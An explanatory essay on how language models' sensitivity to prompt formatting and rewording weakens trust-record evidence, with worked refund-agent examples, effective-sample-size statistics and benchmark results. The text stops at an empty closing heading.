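# Prompt-format and paraphrase sensitivity of language models as a problem for trust evidence

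## Trust records, and what counts as a change of phrasing

A trust model is a rule that predicts an agent's future conduct from records of its past conduct and any reports or credentials about it. Computer scientists developed such models for online markets and networks of software agents, where strangers must decide whether to deal with one another. Many software agents now run on large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, which can trigger actions. A language model's answers can change when somebody rewords a request, reorders it or just changes its spacing, which raises doubt about how well the records predict an agent's future conduct.

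In a hypothetical shop, a language-model agent handles refunds. A payments company has sent the agent 100 valid refund requests, all in one template, and the agent has honoured 98. A second company now wants to deal with the shop. Its requests concern the same sorts of orders under the same refund policy, but its staff word them differently. How useful the first company's trust record (the stored outcomes of its past interactions) is to the second company depends on whether the agent behaves the same way when the phrasing changes. Phrasing here means the exact text and layout in which a request reaches the model.

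### From a record to a prediction

One of the simplest trust models is the beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002) designed for electronic commerce and described in *The Beta Reputation System*. It needs two counts, r good outcomes and s bad ones. The model treats each interaction as a draw from a process with an unknown probability of a good outcome, starts from the position that every value of that probability is equally likely, and revises this belief as outcomes come in. The revised belief follows a beta distribution, and its mean serves as the prediction:

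(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

With no record, the formula gives 1/2. Seven good outcomes and one bad give 0.8, and the refund agent's record gives 99/102, or about 0.97. The added 1 and 2 come from the starting belief and matter less as the record grows. To pool reports from several parties, the model adds up their counts, provided that the reports are independent. A hundred outcomes under one template may not be independent, as the next section explains.

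Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) use the same formula in *TRAVOS*, a model for agents that form temporary partnerships over a computing network. They add a measure of confidence, defined as the probability that the agent's true success rate lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. For 98 successes in 100 and a margin of 0.05, confidence is about 0.99. The evaluating agent asks witnesses for their counts only when confidence falls below a set threshold.

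TRAVOS weighs each witness by that witness's past accuracy. Suppose a witness reports a success rate of 0.97. The evaluator looks up the witness's earlier reports in the same band (0.8 to 1, say, if there are five bands) and counts how its own interactions turned out after those reports. It uses the counts to calculate the probability that the true rate for such cases lies inside the band. If that probability is 0.5, TRAVOS moves the witness's estimate halfway to 0.5, the value for complete ignorance, so 0.97 becomes 0.735. It adjusts the spread of the estimate in the same proportion, so the report counts as fewer observations.

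Teacy and colleagues built this procedure to deal with liars and with agents that treat some partners better than others. It would also penalise an honest witness who merely worded requests differently. If the refund agent responded well to the first company's template and badly to the second company's, the second company would come to regard the first as an inaccurate source, and there would be no way to identify the wording as the cause from the calculation.

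A broader model, FIRE, comes from Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*. It draws on four sources:

- direct experience, which here means the second company's own dealings with the refund agent;
- witness reports, such as the first company's 98 out of 100;
- role-based rules, for example a preset belief that authorised dealers keep to their manufacturer's standards;
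- certified references, which the agent collects from past partners and presents when asked.

The references probably overstate how good the agent is, since it can choose which ones to show. FIRE takes a weighted mean of the ratings from each source, giving recent ratings more weight, and then combines the sources according to how reliable each appears. Huynh and colleagues assume for the time being that witnesses and referees are honest. Each rating in FIRE has five parts: the agent that gives it, the agent that receives it, the quality being rated (honesty, say), the interaction, and a score from −1 to +1. No field records how the request was worded. A diligent investigator might be able to trace the original message from the interaction label, but the trust formula does not use the label.

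### The assumption of a stable agent

All of these models use past behaviour to predict future behaviour. As Jøsang and Ismail write, "Past experience with remote transaction partners can be projected into the future". ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, state a stricter assumption, that the beta model represents an agent's behaviour by "a fixed probability distribution over outcomes, invariantly in time". They list both the beta reputation system and TRAVOS as systems that use it. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, attribute the stricter wording to Jøsang and Ismail, whose paper does not contain it and allows for agents that change. Hu and colleagues also give a looser version, that past performance predicts future performance "within some regime". This version is more useful here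 because it leaves open whether a new phrasing falls inside the regime.

Designers of trust models have long worried about stability, mostly over time. They usually address it with decay, which multiplies the old counts by a factor between 0 and 1 with every new outcome. ElSalamouny and colleagues work through the case of five successes followed by a failure. The plain beta formula then predicts success with probability 0.75, while a decay factor of 0.5 lowers the prediction to about 0.5. Decay helps with an agent that has recently got worse, but it does little for the refund agent, which may stay the same all day and still answer the two companies differently. If their requests arrived in alternating batches, a model with strong decay would follow whichever company had written last.

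Two conditions in TRAVOS come closer to the problem. The model applies only to interactions "under similar obligations", because an agent may perform one service well and another badly. When it pools reports, it also requires each agent to behave the same way towards every partner. A reworded refund request meets the first condition because the obligation has not changed, but it may violate the second if the agent's behaviour depends on the wording. Teacy and colleagues had no reason to consider this possibility, because in their simulations a single number between 0 and 1 fixed each provider's behaviour and requests had no text.

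### What a language-model agent responds to

An agent of the newer kind has several parts. The weights are the numbers that training fixed in the model. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, given before any user or other agent writes. Tools let the model act, for example by looking up an order or issuing a payment. The context is all the text the model has at a given moment, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation, any retrieved notes and the request itself. Hu and colleagues add external memory and the surrounding control code to the list. They stress that somebody can change any of these parts separately, and they conclude that reputation cannot work for such agents. A later section examines that claim.

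Rewording a request can change a model's output even when the rest of the context stays fixed. The model receives the context as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and spaces. From that exact sequence it computes a probability for each possible next token; software selects one, appends it and repeats the step. No separate stage first converts the request into a neutral statement of its content. Training often teaches a model to treat two versions of a request alike, but it does not guarantee this for every pair. Each outcome in a trust record therefore comes from one particular text, whether or not anyone kept that text.

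### Four kinds of change

Changes of phrasing fall into four kinds, which the refund case can illustrate.

| Kind of change | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format change | Spacing, separators, letter case, labels or layout; the words stay the same | "Order: 4471; Reason: damaged" becomes "ORDER = 4471, REASON = DAMAGED" |
| Option order | The sequence of the available choices | "Reply APPROVE or REFUSE" becomes "Reply REFUSE or APPROVE" |
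| Paraphrase | The wording of the request, with its meaning intact | "Please refund order 4471, which arrived damaged" becomes "Order 4471 arrived damaged; please return the payment" |
| Instruction wording | The directions around the request | "Decide whether the policy allows this refund" becomes "Check this refund against the policy and give a decision" |

The changes of phrasing that researchers test can be very small. One prompt in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) opens by telling the model that it is "a very helpful AI assistant", and a variant replaces "helpful" with "useful". In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) made two changes to format and two to instruction wording. One format change collapsed the blank space in a request, and the other enclosed the request in neutral labels. Each wording change added a generic sentence about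 using the available tools, one before the request and the other after it.

In all four kinds, whoever makes the change intends to keep the substance of the request the same. Other rewordings add information. If the second company's message contains the sentence "this customer has claimed three refunds this month", the agent may have good reason to hesitate, and a refusal would show that it responds to evidence. A trust model that counted such a refusal as unreliability would be wrong.

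Experiments do not always separate changes of phrasing from changes of relevant fact. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) altered 2,939 personal dilemmas from an online forum whose users ask whether they have behaved badly. Some alterations changed a morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather. Others added an admission by the narrator, such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", which a fair judge might well take into account. Two reviewers read 100 of the altered dilemmas and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict. This check is valuable, but it does not show that a changed verdict was unreasonable, because a dilemma can keep its core conflict and still gain a relevant fact.

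A change of phrasing is sometimes hard to tell from a change of meaning. *When Stability Fails* (2026) compares two prompts that ask for a ranked list of twenty genes from the same data but differ slightly in emphasis, so a different list may be a sensible response to a slightly different request. Renaming labels is a subtler case. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a language model judge assigns labels to scientific questions. When the experimenters replaced the label names with neutral codes but kept the definitions word for word, the judge never used the code for "posed but open". The old names had evidently carried connotations that the definitions lacked. A rough but workable test is whether a careful human clerk who saw both versions would have any reason to decide differently.

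### The noise floor

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Software usually selects each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Small variations persist on many commercial services even at temperature 0, which is meant to stop the random selection. The noise floor is how often a model's answer changes when exactly the same prompt runs again. The flip rate is how often the answer changes when the phrasing changes. A flip rate is evidence of a wording effect only to the extent that it exceeds the noise floor.

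A record of 98 out of 100 is compatible with different noise floors, so somebody has to rerun the original requests to measure how often identical runs disagree. If every request had the same independent 98% chance of success, two identical runs would disagree in 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 of cases, or about 4%. If the agent always refused two particular requests and always honoured the other 98, identical runs would never disagree. A flip rate of 4% under the second company's wording would therefore match the expected noise in the first case, but would be a real effect in the second.

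Comparing flip rates with run-to-run variation can completely change how an experiment is interpreted. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that small surface edits to the dilemmas flipped 7.5% of verdicts, but the four models' verdicts also changed in 4–13% of cases on repeated runs, so those flips may not show sensitivity to the edits. Retelling the dilemma from a different point of view flipped 24.3%, well above that range.

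Changes from rewording and changes from identical reruns also need to be measured in the same way. Chen and colleagues gave three models 150 tasks in which the model must turn a request into a correct call to a software tool. Over ten identical runs at temperature 0, between 0.7% and 2.7% of tasks ever changed outcome. The paper's headline result is that variation from wording was 11 to 58 times as large as variation from reruns. But this ratio divides a spread across individual tasks by a spread across whole-test scores, which are bound to be steadier. The appendix also gives task-level figures for the reruns. Since each task simply passes or fails, squaring a task-level standard deviation gives roughly the share of tasks whose outcome differed. By this measure, two wordings disagreed on about 2.7% of tasks for the smaller Llama model, against 0.1% for two identical runs. For Gemini 3.5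 Flash the figures are 3.4% and 1.2%. For the larger Llama model both are about 1%, so these rewordings had no visible effect on it beyond noise. Average scores barely moved for any of the three models, so a trust model tracking only the overall success rate would have missed the changes in individual tasks.

Noise also varies from case to case. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines a language model that compares pairs of answers and declares a win, a loss or a tie. Rerunning the unchanged setup altered 43.4% of verdicts where a separate run had produced an exact tie, but only about 5% where it had produced a wide margin. A noise floor measured on easy refund requests would be too low for borderline ones, so a tester needs to rerun the same cases that the reworded requests cover.

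A model with a low noise floor can still be sensitive to wording. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, identical runs agreed on 93–97% of outcome labels. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91 and 0.95 for the reruns, but only 0.68 between the original prompt and an equivalent rewrite. Some of the models in *When Stability Fails* gave highly stable gene lists under each of two prompts, but the lists differed largely from one prompt to the other. Rerunning the first company's template any number of times would not have exposed such a difference.

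## Theory: what many interactions under one phrasing can show

The first company's record holds 100 outcomes but only one template. If the template happens to suit the refund agent, all 100 outcomes benefit from the same luck. Survey statisticians similarly learn less from ten interviews in one street than from ten interviews in ten streets, because neighbours resemble one another. Their method for discounting the extra interviews also works for trust records, with phrasings in place of streets.

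### A model with two levels

Suppose that each phrasing j has a fixed success rate, p_j, drawn at random from a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). Each interaction under that phrasing succeeds with probability p_j, independently of the other interactions. The beta distribution here describes real differences between phrasings, whereas in the beta reputation system it expressed an evaluator's uncertainty about a single rate.

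The average rate across phrasings is μ = a/(a + b), and the variance of the rates is μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1). A single interaction under a randomly chosen phrasing has variance μ(1 − μ). Dividing the variance of the rates by this total gives the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between phrasings and not within them:

ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

When ρ is 0, every phrasing has the same success rate. When ρ is close to 1, each phrasing either nearly always works or nearly always fails. ρ is also the correlation between two outcomes under the same phrasing.

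ρ can be fairly high even when most phrasings have high success rates. With an average success rate of 0.98 and ρ = 0.25, a is 2.94 and b is 0.06. About 94% of phrasings then have a success rate above 0.9, and roughly one in 200 has a rate below 0.5. An evaluator who used a single phrasing would probably see nothing wrong.

### The effective sample size

Take m interactions under one phrasing and write v for μ(1 − μ). The variance of their total has two parts: each outcome contributes v, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different outcomes contributes ρv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the observed success rate around the average for all phrasings:

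(v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For m independent observations the variance would be v/m. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, takes from Leslie Kish's textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965). Dividing m by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

m_eff = m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

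As m grows, m_eff approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it, because the variance is ρv + (1 − ρ)v/m and more interactions shrink only the second term. The first term comes from the chance choice of phrasing, and only more phrasings can reduce it.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same variance formula to find how many observations a target effective size requires. With ρ = 0.25, an effective size of 3.5 requires 21 interactions under one phrasing, and 3.9 requires 117, but the effective size never reaches 4, however many interactions are added.

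### The refund agent's record

If ρ is 0.25, the design effect for the first company's 100 interactions is 1 + 99 × 0.25 = 25.75, and the effective sample size is about 3.9. If the company had spread the same 100 interactions evenly over 20 phrasings, with five under each, the design effect would have been 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, and the effective sample size would have been 50.

To predict the agent's conduct under a new phrasing, an evaluator can shrink the successes and failures in the same proportion and put them into the beta formula. With one phrasing, the 98 successes become 3.81 and the total becomes 3.88:

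(3.81 + 1) / (3.88 + 2) ≈ 0.82

With 20 phrasings, the scaled record has 49 successes in 50, so the estimate is 50/52, or about 0.96. The unscaled formula gave 0.97 in both cases. The 0.97 estimate is still reasonable for the first company if it keeps its template, because its 100 interactions measured the success rate under that template.

The estimate drops to 0.82 because the scaled record is so small that the formula's starting estimate pulls the result towards 1/2. The drop is not evidence that the agent will mishandle 18% of the second company's requests. An evaluator who already knew that similar agents honour about 95% of valid requests, and gave that knowledge the weight of 20 observations, would get 0.95.

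The change in confidence is more informative. With the scaled counts, the TRAVOS confidence figure falls from 0.99 to about 0.23 for one phrasing and 0.95 for twenty. An evaluator with a threshold of 0.9, for example, would consult witnesses with one phrasing but rely only on its own record with twenty.

A record loses much of the benefit of varied phrasing if most of its interactions use the same template. Suppose 81 of the 100 interactions used one template and the other 19 each used a different wording. The plain success rate then has an effective sample size of about 5.8, because the main template dominates the average. If the evaluator instead weights each phrasing by its own effective sample size, the overall effective sample size rises to about 23.

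Scaling the counts is an approximation, because the design effect corrects a variance, and two records with the same variance need not support the same beliefs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this shortcut a "first-order heuristic" and recommends the beta-binomial distribution, which the two-level model implies for the number of successes under one phrasing. For the one-template record, the beta-binomial calculation gives about 0.81 if every average rate is equally likely beforehand, so the shortcut is close. Survey statisticians also use the shortcut. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, put scaled, non-integer counts into the same beta formula with the same uniform starting belief, and the resulting intervals were among those they recommended.

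Ignoring the phrasing is most misleading when a record has no failures. An agent whose success rate averages 0.9 over all phrasings would complete 100 interactions without a failure about once in 38,000 attempts if outcomes were independent. If ρ is 0.25 and all 100 interactions use one randomly chosen phrasing, it would do so about one time in three. Kaur likewise points out that when safety-test prompts come from a few templates and families of paraphrases, clustering always raises the chance of a clean result.

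### When the correction matters

The size of the problem depends almost entirely on ρ.

| ρ | Most that one phrasing can count for (1/ρ) | 100 interactions, one phrasing: effective size | Estimate for a new phrasing | 100 interactions, 20 phrasings: effective size | Estimate for a new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.9 | 0.82 | 50 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.89 | 71 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 0.96 | 96 | 0.97 |

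At ρ = 0.01 the evaluator could ignore the correction to the estimate, but the record would still lose half its nominal weight. A longer record would lose a larger share, and 1,000 interactions under one template would count as only 91 independent ones. Clustering largely disappears when almost every request has its own wording. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* examined votes from Arena, where people compare answers from pairs of models and seldom reuse a prompt. Allowing for correlation within prompts left the standard errors practically unchanged.

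Intraclass correlations are typically 0.01 to 0.10 in trials that assign whole classes or hospital sites to a teaching method, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. Values for language models are often much higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a within-prompt correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. On the balanced half of their test material, the correlations were 0.50 to 0.93, and ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations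 of 0.59 to 0.95 for repeated attempts at programming problems.

None of these figures is the ρ that the second company needs. The clusters in these studies are different questions or problems, and a high correlation mainly shows that some are consistently harder than others. In the refund case the clusters are different wordings of the same sorts of request, so a high correlation would mean that conduct depends on the wording. A high correlation can even suggest the opposite when the wording varies inside each cluster, as it does in MGSM, a test that puts 250 mathematics problems into several languages, for 2,500 questions in all. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that the standard error on MGSM nearly doubled (a factor of 1.88) after allowing for correlation among versions of a problem, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. This means that a model which solves a problem in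 one language tends to solve it in the others, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that conduct will transfer between wordings. Studies that vary the wording itself, which a later section covers, give more direct estimates.

The formula predicts real test results well. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals, which treat the problems as independent, contained the target score only 51% of the time. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a pilot on other questions and predicted that concentrating the problems in ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49.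 The measured factor on the held-out questions was 3.52. The textbook design effect alone gave a factor of 2.77, which was too low because the 100-template sample used up a large part of the available pool, so its score varied less than the textbook formula assumes.

### Why one phrasing cannot reveal the variation

The analysis so far assumes that ρ is known, but the first company's record is not enough to estimate it. For example, one agent might succeed 98% of the time under every phrasing, while another's success rate ranges from 30% to 100% across phrasings and happens to be 98% under the company's template. Under that template, the two agents produce records with the same statistical properties, including the share of failures, the lengths of unbroken success and the variation from day to day. No analysis of the outcomes can tell the agents apart, because they differ only under phrasings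 the company never used.

In the two-level model, a longer record under one phrasing gives a more precise estimate of p_1, but even an endless record would reveal nothing else. Since p_1 is a single draw from Beta(a, b), it has no spread from which to estimate the variance. For every ρ between 0 and 1, some average rate makes the observed p_1 unsurprising. An evaluator who starts with definite beliefs about the average and ρ may update them slightly based on p_1, but this update comes from the assumed shape of the beta distribution and stops growing once p_1 is known.

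Splitting the 100 interactions into ten batches or rerunning them does not solve this problem, because every batch and every rerun has the same p_1. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, makes the same point about language models that grade answers. Data from one judge under one prompt contain no variation attributable to the judge, so a judge that gives the same score on every rerun may still give a different score when the prompt is reworded.

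Qiu's experiments on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, show how wrong an estimate of precision can be when it comes from a narrow record. Qiu drew 40 tasks at a time and computed a 95% interval by resampling whole repositories within the sample. When the tasks came from eight repositories, the intervals contained the system's score on the full test 91% of the time. With two repositories they contained it 53% of the time, and with one they never did, because resampling a single repository yields no variation between repositories. When Qiu instead took ρ from the results of other systems, the intervals for these concentrated samples contained the full-test score 94–95% of the time, even with a single repository.

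An evaluator can therefore estimate ρ either from the same agent under other phrasings or from other agents under several phrasings. The first method is more direct but needs a fair number of phrasings. In 200 simulated studies with three wordings each, Zhu's estimates of the variance due to wording were correct on average, at 0.177, but had a standard deviation of 0.183. A single study of that size could easily have found no effect or one twice as large. For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu suggests a pilot with at least 15 sources; with six, the predicted spread could be 38% too low or 20% too high.

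Borrowing ρ from other agents takes less work, and results from three earlier systems were nearly enough to plan a test of a typical new one on SWE-bench, but a particular agent may not be typical. Across the submitted systems, ρ for repositories mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. For 100 interactions in one cluster, those values give effective sample sizes of 59 and 12. Qiu concludes that ρ is specific to a pairing of model and test, and that the results do not justify applying one model's ρ to another.

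### If the new phrasings are of a different sort

The model assumes that the second company's wording comes from the same distribution as the recorded phrasings. Suppose the 20 recorded phrasings are all short forms written by the first company's staff, while the second company forwards long, rambling emails from customers. The agent's average success rate might be 0.98 for forms and 0.7 for emails. The scaled estimate would still be 0.96, and testing more variations of the form would make the evaluator more confident in that estimate without correcting the error.

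Kaur makes the general argument with a hypothetical agent that fails only on certain inputs, which testers almost never use and later users nearly always do. A test with no failures then puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. To get a limit, the evaluator must assume some link between test inputs and user inputs, and no amount of test data can replace that assumption. Kaur also found that prompts within two well-known safety benchmarks resembled one another in text at least three times as much as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. These differences in text need not change the agent's behavior, but they make the link harder to take for granted.

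The assumption can also be too pessimistic. If every company in the trade uses one of ten standard forms and the record already covers eight, most future requests will arrive in a form the agent has seen. The simple formula assumes an unlimited supply of new phrasings, so it would overstate the remaining uncertainty. Qiu found that omitting the correction for a limited supply caused errors of 13–35% in the predicted spread.

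### If somebody chooses the phrasing

An average success rate over phrasings is useful only if nobody chooses the phrasings for their results. In the earlier example, with an average rate of 0.98 and ρ = 0.25, the agent succeeds less than 90% of the time on about 6% of phrasings. A rival that wanted to discredit the agent and tried 50 random phrasings would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of these. With 500 tries, it would have about a 90% chance of finding a phrasing on which the agent fails more often than it succeeds. When a rival can choose the phrasing, the evaluator needs to know the worst success rate the rival can find with a given effort, which neither the average nor the effective sample size provides.

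Selection can also distort the record. If the shop tested 20 templates and gave its partners the best one, the 98 successes came from a favourable phrasing, and the true average across phrasings is likely to be lower. The scaled formula accounts for the chance that a randomly drawn phrasing is favourable, but does not correct for choosing a phrasing because it performed well.

Deliberate attacks are also harder to count. If an expert sends 100 probes, adapting each to the previous reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. For a second trial, someone has to start the whole procedure again independently. Entering a failed attack in a trust record as 100 good outcomes would therefore overstate the evidence.

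### If hard requests are more sensitive than easy ones

The model uses one ρ for all requests, but sensitivity to phrasing can vary by type of request. Suppose the agent honours 99% of straightforward refund requests under any phrasing, but honours 95% of borderline but valid requests under half of all phrasings and 25% under the other half. For borderline requests alone, ρ is about 0.51. If only one request in ten is borderline, ρ for all requests together is about 0.03, which looks almost harmless.

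The first company's 98 successes fit this agent well if its template is a good one. With the pooled ρ, the scaled formula predicts a success rate of about 0.95 under a new phrasing. If half of the second company's requests are borderline and its wording is a bad one, the actual rate will be 0.62. The record contains only about ten borderline requests, and at ρ = 0.51 these count as fewer than two independent observations.

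Studies differ in how much of the clustering they attribute to difficulty. In Qiu's SWE-bench data, adjusting for task difficulty lowered the typical ρ for repositories from 0.034 to 0.012. Zhang and Martinez asked their models to rate the difficulty of each item, and these ratings accounted for between 0% and 35% of the excess variation. A difference between templates may also have nothing to do with wording. If the first company used one template for damaged goods and another for late deliveries, the calculated ρ would reflect both the wording and the type of claim. Isolating the effect of wording would require sending the same mix of claims under each template.

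The natural remedy seems to be estimating a separate ρ for each level of difficulty, which requires enough phrasings at every level. Franco and colleagues faced a similar choice with survey data. They call a constant intraclass correlation across groups a restrictive assumption but still use it, because in their simulations the gain in stability outweighed the potential bias. A trust model with few borderline cases on record may also have to use a single ρ, which would make it overconfident about the requests where wording matters most.

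## Experiments on questions with a correct answer

Researchers have mostly studied phrasing with test questions that have a known answer, because a tester can mark each reply right or wrong and see whether a rewording changes the mark. Answering such questions differs from deciding refunds, but the experiments are large. They measure how much a model's success rate varies between phrasings and how often rewording a single question changes the model's answer, both of which matter to a trust record.

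### Searching for the best and worst format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced FormatSpread, a method for measuring how much accuracy depends on a prompt's layout. It starts from a grammar, a set of rules for building layouts out of fields. Each field has a descriptor (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for text. The rules join fields with a chosen spacing and can label a list of options with letters, digits or Roman numerals. Two formats are equivalent if they combine the same descriptors by the same rules, so they can differ in separators, spacing, labels and letter case, but not in their words. Extra restrictions exclude layouts that nobody would plausibly write.

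Testing every format on every question would take too much computation, so FormatSpread estimates the accuracy gap between the best and worst formats from a limited number of answers. It gives each format's accuracy a beta distribution, as the beta reputation system does for an agent's success rate. In each round, the program draws a random value from every distribution, picks the format with the highest draw, tests it on a small batch of new questions and updates that format's distribution. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, concentrates the budget on formats that may be the best. A second search looks for the worst. With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, the estimated gap came within 1 percentage point of the true gap. Dividing the budget equally among the formats gave an error of 4 points.

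Sclar and colleagues tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in most prompts. Even with only ten random formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The headline figure, a gap of 76 points, came from Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from 2023. On a task that involved labelling passages by type of stereotype, accuracy rose from 4% to 83% when spaces replaced the colons after "passage" and "answer".

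The gap between the best and worst formats grows as the tester tries more of them. Going from ten formats to twenty would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of the tasks. The gap therefore matters most when a rival picks the wording, because a partner who happens to use one of the formats will usually see a smaller difference.

The results also suggest that it is hard to predict which formats will work. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. The researchers also built chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did about a third of the time, as would be expected if the three accuracies were in random order. An evaluator with records of a model's accuracy under two similar templates would therefore have little basis for predicting its accuracy under a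 third.

### One character between examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tested 30 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with subjects from history to mathematics. The gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers could put any of the three models in first place by choosing the separator.

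GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, had an even larger gap, from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an at sign. But most separators made a much smaller difference than this gap suggests. The model's average over all the separators was 69%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance.

Part of the problem may be that the models failed to separate one example from the next. Qwen2.5 7B gained 14 points on MMLU when the instructions named the separator. A refund request with no worked examples would not pose this difficulty.

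### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with newer models. It applied 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice tests and ran eight models on the altered versions: Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 from OpenAI, and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. The changes fall into four groups. For four of the models, the table gives the average accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the worst change in each group when the prompts included no worked examples.

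| Group | Changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typing errors, missing small words, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Additions | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
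| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | None |

The paper's headline figure is an average drop of up to about 21%. Padding with quotation marks had an effect of that size on Llama 3.1 8B, halving its accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. Some other drops were larger. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 27 points, and certain pairs of changes cut its accuracy on MMLU by as much as 45%. Real messages often combine several oddities, so the results for single changes may understate the drop a careless sender would encounter.

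Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes had kept their meaning. GPT-5 flagged five as having lost information needed for the answer. Human annotators agreed with its labels on 94% of the cases that both reviewed.

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between two neighbours. Without worked examples, the correlation between the old and new rankings was at least 0.80 for most changes (1 means an identical order), but fell to between 0.63 and 0.67 for quotation marks and line breaks. A buyer who chooses between two similar agents using records from one template could easily pick the wrong one for another template.

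A model can also copy damaged text from the prompt into its output. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, word-level changes to the prompt cut the success rate of Qwen3 32B from 37% to 1%. The model copied split words from the prompt into its code, which then failed to run. An agent could similarly make the right decision about a refund but fail to carry it out because it copied a garbled order number into the command.

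### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Brittlebench also divides the variation in a model's marks into two parts. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Some questions are hard for the model under every phrasing, and others are easy under every phrasing; the variance of the per-question averages measures this difference in difficulty. The rest is variation within questions. A question that the model gets right under a fraction f of the phrasings contributes f(1 − f), which is 0 if the mark never changes and 0.25 if the model is right half the time. In symbols, with D for the question and P for the phrasing:

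Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The prompt's share, the second term divided by the total, was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

These shares are upper bounds on the effect of the changes tested, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question only once. Suppose a model gets a question right on half of all runs, whatever the wording. Over sixteen versions it will be right about eight times, and the calculation will attribute all of this variation to the prompt. To separate out this noise, a tester would have to run every version several times. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0, which should at least have reduced the noise.

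The bound applies only to this collection of changes. Romanou and colleagues point out that a harsher one would automatically raise the prompt's share. They also score answers only as right or wrong, so a model that switches from one wrong answer to another appears perfectly stable.

### Typing errors and paraphrases

For the second company, it matters whether its requests are clean rewordings or full of mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to typing errors and at most 0.4 to any of the three kinds of paraphrase. GPT-5 lost 9.3 points to typing errors and between 4.6 and 5.7 to paraphrases. On average, a record would therefore transfer well to carefully reworded questions with Claude Opus 4.5, but less well with GPT-5.

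However, the default setting gave every word a 50% chance of a typing error, a higher rate than most business correspondence would have. The paraphrases may also have been unusually easy, because another language model, GPT-4o, wrote them and may have put the questions into more standard language. Customers' own rewordings could be harder to follow.

It is also unclear whether the rewording itself caused GPT-5's losses on paraphrases. Every change except padding lowered the model's score by at least 3.5 points, even adding a persona or an emotional phrase, which left the question's wording unchanged. The estimates are imprecise too. The 95% interval for the model's worst paraphrase loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points because the effect varied greatly among the six tests.

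### Stable averages and changing answers

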